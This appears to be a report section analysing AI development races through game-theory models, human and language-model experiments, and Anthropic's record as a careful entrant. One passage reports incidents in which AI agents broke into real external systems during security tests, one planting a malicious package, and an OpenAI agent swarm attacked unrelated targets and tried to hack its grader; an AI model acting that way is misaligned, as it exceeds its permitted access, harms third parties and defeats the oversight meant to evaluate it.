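### When safe play spreads

Suppose the race is short, so that the prize *B* matters far more than the earnings along the way. A safe team needs *W* rounds to finish and an unsafe team needs *W*/*s*. Han and colleagues measure payoffs per round, so finishing sooner counts as a gain. Two safe teams share the prize and get *B*/(2*W*) each. Two unsafe teams get *s* times as much, but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Both teams are therefore better off being safe if

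*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

When a safe team meets an unsafe one, the unsafe team wins the whole prize and the safe team gets almost nothing. A team that is equally likely to meet either kind does better by being safe only if

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

The second threshold matters because the teams in this model tend to copy teams that earn more rather than calculate their best strategy. They belong to a large population and race each other in pairs. Safe play tends to spread above the threshold and unsafe play below it.

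If unsafe development is 50% faster, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, the teams would all earn more if they were all safe, but unsafe play spreads. By this report's calculation, the game here is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of 67% (1 − 1/(2*s*)) and a stag hunt above that. Below 33%, unsafe play spreads and also earns the teams more. Han and colleagues count only the teams' earnings as welfare, so this result does not show that unsafe play is good for anyone else.

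With *N* teams in each race, the first threshold stays the same and the second becomes

1 − 1/(*N* × *H* × *s*),

where *H* is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins. The table applies these formulas to several speeds.

| Speed of unsafe development | Safe play is better for all the teams | Safe play spreads, two teams | Safe play spreads, five teams |
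|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | above 20% | above 73% | above 93% |
| 1.5 | above 33% | above 78% | above 94% |
| 2 | above 50% | above 83% | above 96% |
| 3 | above 67% | above 89% | above 97% |

In a very long race, earnings in each round matter more than the distant prize, and the conflict can reverse. With Han and colleagues' main parameter values and no chance of getting caught, teams that start safe and then copy their rival's last move do better than unsafe teams once the risk exceeds 25%. But at any risk up to 50%, the teams would earn more if they were all unsafe. Between those two levels, a regulator that cared only about the teams' earnings would encourage them to take more risks.

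### A few committed safe teams

A careful lab might hope that others will follow its example. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) tested this in simulations where each team races, and can copy, only the teams it is linked to.

When every team has four neighbors on a grid, the results are almost the same as when everyone races everyone. In networks where a few teams, called hubs, have many links and most have few, unsafe play becomes less common in the zone of conflict but does not disappear. A hub takes part in more races and adds up its earnings from all of them, so its neighbors are likely to copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each team's earnings by its number of links, most of the reduction in unsafe play vanished.

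They then made some teams always choose safe development, starting with those with the most links. In a short race with a 50% risk of a setback, unsafe play fell sharply as these hubs were committed, fell less as moderately connected teams followed, and then leveled off. But when every team raced every other, committing 10% of them to safety barely affected the rest. This makes sense, since a committed team loses to every unsafe team it meets and so gives others little reason to copy it.

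Unsafe play declined only slightly further when Cimpeanu and colleagues committed a tenth of the hubs to safety and gave them payoffs so high that any neighbor comparing itself with them would copy them.

A new lab usually has few links, and teams with few links have the least influence in these simulations. There are also only a few leading AI labs, and they mostly compete directly with one another, so the version in which everyone races everyone may describe them better than a network of 1,000 teams does. The simulations therefore give little support to the idea that a newcomer can make others careful just by setting an example.

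### What people chose

People have played out AI races in richer settings than this. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about possible AI futures. Those lessons rely on the facilitators' impressions, whereas a controlled experiment can vary one thing at a time.

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online and analyzed the choices of 338. Players took the roles of two competing companies. In each round, a Safe choice moved a player one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid slightly more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

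The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which took away everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 units at a maximum risk of 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. Two players were therefore better off both choosing Safe when the maximum risk was above about 13%.

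Domingos and Han modeled the game with a population of players who copy successful strategies, including strategies that repeat the opponent's last move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model predicts 99% Unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%.

The predicted collapse at 90% happens because only the winner can lose its earnings to the setback. Suppose one player always chooses Unsafe, while the other starts with Safe and then copies its opponent. Over nine rounds, the average length of a race, the copier ends half a step behind and keeps about 17 units. The winner earns 118 but has a 90% chance of losing it all, so its expected payoff is 12. (These figures are this report's calculation.) At a maximum risk of 60%, the winner's expected payoff is 47 units, so coming second is no longer attractive.

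People behaved quite differently. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 56% at 60% and 56% at 90%. At the highest risk, a winner who chose Unsafe that often had about a 50% chance of losing everything. Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and they found no difference. They added the 10% group later. It chose Unsafe somewhat more often, but 69% of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% in the other groups. The difference was no longer statistically significant in an analysis that adjusted for nationality, other characteristics and the influence of paired players on each other.

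Domingos and Han could match these results only by assuming that players respond only weakly to differences in earnings and sometimes switch strategies at random. People's willingness to take risks, as measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices in the race.

The best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's last move. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the opponent played Unsafe as after the opponent played Safe. Players chose Unsafe 58% of the time overall, so this report estimates that they chose it about 67% of the time after an Unsafe move and 47% after a Safe one.

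The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, falling behind made an Unsafe choice more likely, but the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate was that falling behind made Unsafe choices less likely. Domingos and Han also looked for these patterns only after their planned comparisons had found nothing. The results therefore only weakly support the prediction, in the model by Stafford and colleagues, that a laggard may gamble to catch up.

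### What language models chose

Pham and colleagues gave the same two-player game to seven language models. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

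The next table shows how the choices changed with the maximum risk. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the copying model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
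| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, but none came close to the predicted collapse. The two GPT models hardly responded to the risk. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at 10% risk and almost never at 90%, and its average of 33% suggests it rarely chose Unsafe at 60%. This is close to the best policy for two players who act together. But Claude Opus 5 played only against itself, so its restraint was never tested against a less careful opponent.

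Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two GPT models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of teams, although Han and colleagues' thresholds suggest it should. This is only weak evidence against the thresholds, because Pham and colleagues ran just ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with group size.

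GPT-5.4-nano's rates in these larger races are far above its 54% with two players. Pham and colleagues did not run a matching two-player version, so either the third competitor or the different instructions could have made the model more reckless.

The models played much more uniformly than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into 11 common patterns. All 11 appeared among the human players, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception, as about half its games fit none of the patterns. Some uniformity is expected because each model is a single system playing repeatedly, while the human sample has 340 different people. This uniformity would matter more if competing labs relied on the same model for advice, because they might then all make the same mistake.

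A model's choices also depended heavily on how the researchers described its role. Changing the description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The human groups with different maximum risks differed by only 8 points. A lab's instructions to an AI adviser could therefore affect its advice more than the actual danger does.

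It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Pham and colleagues report no such test for the seven models above.

### A careful player in these games

The human results support the prediction that competitors respond to each other's carelessness, but count against the prediction that people choose safety when their private risk is high enough. The first result is more useful to a lab thinking of joining the race, because it is evidence about the corner-cutting response.

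The opponent's last move may not cause the difference between 67% and 47%, because the experiment did not assign the opponents' moves at random and both players may have been reacting to something earlier in their race. If it does, a player who always chose Safe would lower its opponent's share of Unsafe choices from the average of 58% to about 47%. At a maximum risk of 60%, the opponent's risk of a setback after winning would then fall from 35% to 28%, a corner-cutting response of −7 points by this report's calculation.

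Even if the effect is real, it comes from comparing a careful opponent with an ordinary one, so it is evidence about replacing a careless lab with a careful one. It provides little evidence about adding a lab, because every race in the experiment had exactly two people.

The player who always chose Safe would also lose to anyone who chose Unsafe even once, because a single Unsafe move puts the rival half a step ahead at the finish. Against most of the people in the experiment, that player's chance of winning would be close to zero. A careful lab in this position could do good only by influencing its rivals.

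In the experiment, a player who lets a reckless opponent win is safe from the setback, but a lab that stays out of the AI race can still suffer a catastrophe that a rival causes. A real catastrophe could therefore make people keener to win, if they trust themselves more than their opponent, or more careful, if they mind harming others. The experiment cannot measure which effect is larger, because the prize was only £2 and there were no victims.

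Researchers could test entry directly by letting two people start a race and offering a third the chance to join. Some newcomers would have to promise publicly to choose Safe in every round, and a setback would wipe out everyone's earnings, including those of anyone who stayed out.

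## Anthropic as the careful entrant

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 with the stated aim of making AI safer. The company now competes with OpenAI and Google to build the most capable models. Its entry is similar to a careful player joining a race already under way, which nobody has yet tested in an experiment. Anthropic's record provides some evidence about every term in the break-even formula, but nobody can observe how the same years would have gone without it, so any estimate of its effect on the race is partly a guess.

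### The argument for joining

Amodei explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic's founders hoped to make AI safer across the industry. They would publish safety techniques that other companies could adopt, and use responsible practices to attract talented people, which would make competitors want to match those practices. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and distinguishes it from a race to finish a safe system before someone else finishes an unsafe one.

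On this account, Anthropic does good mainly by influencing its rivals, whether or not it wins. In the formula, its case depends more on a negative corner-cutting response, meaning that rivals cut fewer corners because it is in the race, than on a large safety margin. Suppose a lab is no safer than its rivals, has a one-in-three chance of winning, and brings decisive AI forward by three months, with each month adding 1 point of risk. By this report's calculation, its presence must lower the rivals' risk by 4.5 points for it to break even.

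Amodei also makes the more familiar argument about who would win if Anthropic stayed out. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers." Here the safety margin does matter, but the rival is a foreign government rather than OpenAI.

Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence on the others, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field." He adds that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't in the lead, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, treats this as a reason not to lead. Anthropic's strategy induces others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices, and Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate.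 A lab that stayed slightly behind would have less influence and a lower chance of winning, but it would probably accelerate the field by fewer months.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), is less sure that joining was wrong. He has no confident answer about whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one can do it more safely than the competition. But he argues that a company that takes on this responsibility has an even greater responsibility to do everything it can to change the circumstances that made the choice necessary.

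### How likely Anthropic is to win

By late 2026 Anthropic was at or near the front. In September, Karpf (2026) described it as winning the race in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, an essay critical of the company. Its lead is probably short, though. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (reported in Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to end up less than a month ahead.

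If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were the only contenders and equally likely to win, Anthropic's chance would be about 33%. In Gan's model, a one-month lead would raise its chance of winning the commercial prize only to 35%, by this report's calculation. The same lead could matter more for building the decisive system first, because AI advances quickly near the end of the takeoff period.

Under the formula, Anthropic needs a smaller safety margin now than it did when it was small. With three lost months and the other figures from the earlier example, a lab with a 10% chance of winning needs a margin of 48 points, while one with a one-in-three chance needs 13. But a lab raises its chance of winning mostly by building more capable models, which can also add to the acceleration. The 13-point figure applies only if the lab raised its chance from 10% without adding to the three lost months.

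### Months added

Anthropic's early record on acceleration includes one clear act of restraint. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic opened Claude to the public the following March. If an earlier release of Claude would have set off the same rush as ChatGPT, holding it back delayed that rush by about half a year. If Claude would have drawn less attention, the delay was shorter.

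Later, Anthropic pushed the frontier forward itself. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, reports in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that the company's Mythos system found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser. Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, to the public in June 2026. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended, citing national security.

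The post *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* argues that because there are few real frontier labs, Anthropic's presence puts some pressure on OpenAI to release products with less care. This could happen even if OpenAI's managers never thought about catastrophe, because companies also delay releases to fix ordinary bugs and security flaws. The post concludes that Anthropic shortens timelines "at least a little," though not that much.

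In an online discussion in 2023, one critic guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months over roughly the previous nine months. The critic believed that OpenAI had released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without Anthropic, and based the figure on an estimate of how much earlier, but offered no evidence about OpenAI's plans. The critic thought the true figure might be higher because early releases attract investment and talent that speed up later work.

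A defender of careful labs replied that if ChatGPT had come out later, research would have continued at nearly full speed, GPT-4 would have been just as impressive, and policymakers would have started paying attention later. The defender had worried much more about acceleration in mid-2022, but thought one more lab could add little to the rush once ChatGPT was out. If that is right, how many months of acceleration a newcomer adds depends heavily on when it joins.

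Even if the estimate of three to five months is correct, the harm depends on whether those months are lost before or during takeoff. This report's own calculation leaves out corner-cutting and assumes a lab with a one-in-three chance of winning. At the 2022 estimate of 0.08 points for each month lost before takeoff, the total harm is at most 0.4 points, and the lab breaks even with a margin of about 1 point. At Gan's 2.1 points for each month lost during takeoff, it needs a margin of 19 to 32 points to break even.

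Anthropic's money and staff are easier to document than how many months, if any, it has accelerated AI. It raised $124 million in its first large funding round in 2021. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that it had a record-breaking stock market debut in November 2026. Nobody knows how much of this capital would otherwise have gone to OpenAI or Google, and how much would have stayed out of AI. In the small model of scarce resources, a cautious public lab brought AGI forward by a year if its resources were new, but delayed it by 16 months if they came from existing firms.

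The founding team came from OpenAI. If they had stayed, they might have made OpenAI more careful or sped it up, and probably would have done some of both. Amodei had co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3. That work happened before Anthropic existed, so it can't be an effect of founding the company, though critics sometimes count it against Anthropic.

### Safety grades and incidents

The Future of Life Institute publishes one of the most detailed outside comparisons of AI companies' safety practices. For its July 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies, including public documents and survey answers. Seven experts then graded the companies in six domains, although not every expert graded every domain. The overall score is the average across domains, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

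| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

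(The index gives OpenAI a C in its tables and a C+ in its text.)

Anthropic has the highest overall score, which is some evidence that its safety margin is positive. But the formula uses the difference between two probabilities of catastrophe, and the grades don't give those probabilities. Even if the grades ranked the companies perfectly by risk, the same grades would fit a risk of 10% for Anthropic and 40% for OpenAI, a margin of 30 points, or 49% and 50%, a margin of one point.

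The overall score also mixes practices that have little to do with catastrophe, such as watermarking, with others that matter a great deal. The domain closest to the formula is existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling very powerful systems. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a D+ in that domain, and one reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate."

Most of the evidence comes from what companies choose to disclose, and the institute can't verify it independently. For example, it couldn't assess how much each company spends on protecting its models from theft. A grade may therefore understate the safety of a secretive company or overstate that of an open company that explains its plans well.

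The margin also depends on which rival would win in Anthropic's place. Anthropic is about half a grade point ahead of the average of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and two points ahead of xAI. If Anthropic's absence would mainly have helped OpenAI and Google, the gap to the worst companies is a poor measure of the benefit of joining.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic could succeed if making AI safe mainly takes competence and genuine concern, but that the outlook is grim whoever wins if the problem is much harder. With the same practices and grades, Anthropic's safety margin could be large in the first case but would be close to zero in the second.

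Anthropic has also reported on its own failures. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup error gave them access to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, put a malicious package in a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and gave too little weight to signs that the systems were real. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

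Other companies had similar failures. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report that Meta and Google confirmed incidents of their own. Amodei considers an incident at OpenAI more serious than those elsewhere. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system grading them.

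A count of such incidents can't measure the safety margin either, because the count depends on how capable the models are, how often a company tests them and how much it discloses. The incidents do show that Anthropic's precautions failed for a fairly ordinary reason, a wrong setting, and that its models then behaved badly. Anyone who assumes that Anthropic's own risk is close to zero has to explain why the same could not happen with a much more capable system.

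### What rivals copied

Amodei's main evidence for the race to the top comes from hiring. He asks people who join because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. "Almost without fail," he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that some candidates may praise the practice to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it. CA23, who criticizes Anthropic's strategy at length, still thinks the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

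The spread of safety frameworks is easier to check. In these documents, a company says which dangerous capabilities it will test for and how it will respond. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. Five of the nine companies in the index now have one. But the British government had asked companies for safety policies before a summit in November 2023, and at another summit in Seoul in 2024, many companies promised to write frameworks. Some would probably have written them without Anthropic's example.

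Embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access like that of employees, may be a newer case. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having them, and later that month the White House Accord called for outside audits at all six companies that signed it. The timing fits Amodei's account, though again it can't show what the companies would have agreed to otherwise.

Competition has weakened other commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted or dropped promises to pause on their own if their systems approach dangerous thresholds, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with a promise to consider pausing. One reviewer judged that this retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board."

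That reviewer may blame Anthropic too much. In April 2025, before Anthropic weakened its promises, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements in response to competitors. All four companies were under similar pressure, so they might have weakened their promises even if none had copied another. But Anthropic contributed to that pressure, and its actions did not stop the others from weakening their promises.

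Most of the practices that spread take a company little time, while the promises that weakened could have delayed it much longer. Whether rivals cut more or fewer corners in response to Anthropic therefore depends on which matter more for safety. If frameworks and audits catch dangerous systems that companies would otherwise have deployed, Anthropic may have made its rivals safer overall. But rivals that copied these practices are not much safer if only a willingness to stop prevents catastrophe.

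### How far one lab can slow down

Anthropic's recent attempts to slow down are the best evidence of how much restraint a careful lab will accept on its own. In June 2026 it supported a pause, but only if other well-funded leading labs, in more than one country, stopped on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). That same week, OpenAI said that no single lab should decide the pace of innovation and that democratic governments must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

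Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that Anthropic's call was genuine. He told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for changing course. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to help build the next generation of AI, and the incident at OpenAI had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents might do. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. He proposed embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The evaluators were the only one of these measures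 that Anthropic committed to without waiting for anyone else.

Karpf reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing.

In the November essay, Amodei went further and proposed a law that would forbid companies from using a much more capable model to improve future models for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic would wait 14 days on its own, as an experiment. It had also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said Anthropic would extend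 the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would go beyond each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Like Amodei's longer waiting period, these limits would bind competitors too.

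Critics thought the 14-day wait was far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that Anthropic would lose control six model generations after full self-improvement begins. Waiting 14 days at each generation would then delay the loss of control by 84 days. He objects that Amodei recommends longer waits but won't adopt them unless competitors do the same.

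The delay could be even shorter than 84 days, because the rule only keeps Anthropic from using its newest model for capability research, and its staff can still use the previous one. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. By this report's calculation, 14 days without any AI help would then set Anthropic back about a week. Losing only the newest model must set it back less than that, so six waits would add up to a delay of less than six weeks. If later models speed up research much more than their predecessors did, each wait would set Anthropic back by closer to the full 14 days.

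Gan's three-lab model gives a rough estimate of how much such delays would lower the probability of catastrophe. If one of the three labs arrived 84 days later than planned, the probability would fall from 75% to about 73%. If all three did, it would fall to about 69%. Six 60-day waits would add up to almost a year, and a common rule that delays every lab by 12 months lowers the probability to 47%. The 84-day figures are this report's own, and all of these figures assume that each wait delays a lab by its full length. Even if one lab slows almost to a halt, the probability falls only to 57%.

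Amodei calls the six-week postponement "very substantial" in such a close race. By this report's calculation, arriving six weeks late in Gan's model would cut a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize from 33% to 31%. The drop is small, but Gan chose the value of a head start to match an assumption about how hard labs race. If customers or investors punish a delay more severely than in the model, Amodei may be right.

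A broader debate is whether a careful lab should stop. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) argues against the view that companies should "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" whatever their rivals do. Alexander would prefer a global pause. If that fails, he wants the leading safety-minded companies to pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts, and to use the time for alignment research with very advanced AI. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him accepting that these companies may not agree to do so.

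If they do fail, Anthropic could rely only on its own lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if safety advances at half the firms' top speed, a one-month lead lets the leader stay at the safety threshold for two months. A joint pause could last longer, because the companies would need to worry only about rivals behind them both.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a middle course between stopping for good and waiting for an agreement. One lab would stop its capability research, define the pause in its own terms and move staff to alignment and products. If the others did not follow, it would resume. In Gan's model, if a lab tried this for three months and failed, its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to about 29%, again by this report's calculation. Irving admits that a conditional promise requires acting on ambiguous evidence, which companies are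 not used to doing. But a real pause would show rivals, with limited loss to the lab, that it is willing to stop.

### Overrating one's own safety

The case for a careful lab keeping its place in the race depends on the lab actually being careful. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, compares Alexander's plan with an openly domineering one from an American technology entrepreneur. Buterin writes that the tone is very different, but both plans amount to "we are the good guys, and so we should accelerate." A lab that wrongly believed it was one of the good guys would find the same argument just as convincing.

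Even an honest lab is likely to overrate itself if it joins because its estimate is high. Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse. When several oil companies bid on a field, the one with the highest estimate of how much oil it holds bids the most. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest is probably too high, so the winner tends to overpay.

The following example is this report's own. Suppose that the true safety margins of groups that consider joining average zero, with a typical spread (standard deviation) of 10 points. Each group estimates its own margin with a typical error of 10 points, and both follow a bell curve. A group's best guess should then be

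expected margin = estimate × spread² / (spread² + error²).

Because spread and error are equal, a lab should halve its estimate. If it measures a margin of 24 points, it should expect a true margin of 12. In the earlier three-month example, where the break-even margin was 18, the lab would think it was lowering the total risk by 1.5 points, but on average it would raise the risk by 1.5 points. It would have to measure a margin of 36 to expect a true margin of 18.

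About 10% of the groups would measure a margin above 18 points and join. Their true margins would average about 12 points, so the typical careful entrant in this example makes catastrophe more likely, even though each calculated its margin honestly.

The chance that some group joins by mistake grows with the number of groups considering it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named a related problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning groups can take an action that affects everyone, the most optimistic group decides whether it happens. Suppose ten groups are each exactly as safe as the existing labs. Each has a 4% chance of mistakenly measuring a margin above 18, but the chance that at least one does so and joins is 31%. A group that knows others have considered the same opportunity and declined should take that as evidence against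 joining.

Anthropic's defenders could reply that it was not a random group, because its founders had worked on AI safety for years. If groups like that have an average margin of 10 points, a measurement of 24 implies an expected margin of 17, still slightly below 18. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, would ask for more than a narrow pass. He argues that people who keep building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason, so uncertainty should count against them.

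A better reply is that outside audits can reduce the error. The table shows what a lab that measures 24 points should believe under different assumptions.

| Source of the estimate | Typical error | Expected margin | Chance that the margin exceeds 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own judgment | 10 points | 12 points | 20% |
| The same, for groups that average 10 points | 10 points | 17 points | 44% |
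| A perfect audit of the lab alone | 7 points | 16 points | 36% |
| Audits of the lab and its rivals | 5 points | 19 points | 61% |

The safety margin is the difference between the careful lab's risk and its rivals', so auditing only the careful lab is not enough. The example assumes that half of the error variance comes from judging the rivals, and even a perfect audit of the careful lab would not reduce that half. Anthropic's agreement with METR therefore helps less than the same access at every company would.

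Auditors may also share the lab's bias. Karpf expects embedded evaluators who earn far less than Anthropic's staff to eventually apply for jobs there, and quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't revoke. If the lab and the auditors all overrated its margin by 5 points, a measurement of 24 should have been 19. Even with the smaller error from auditing every company, the expected margin would be about 15 points, and the lab would again join when it should have stayed out.
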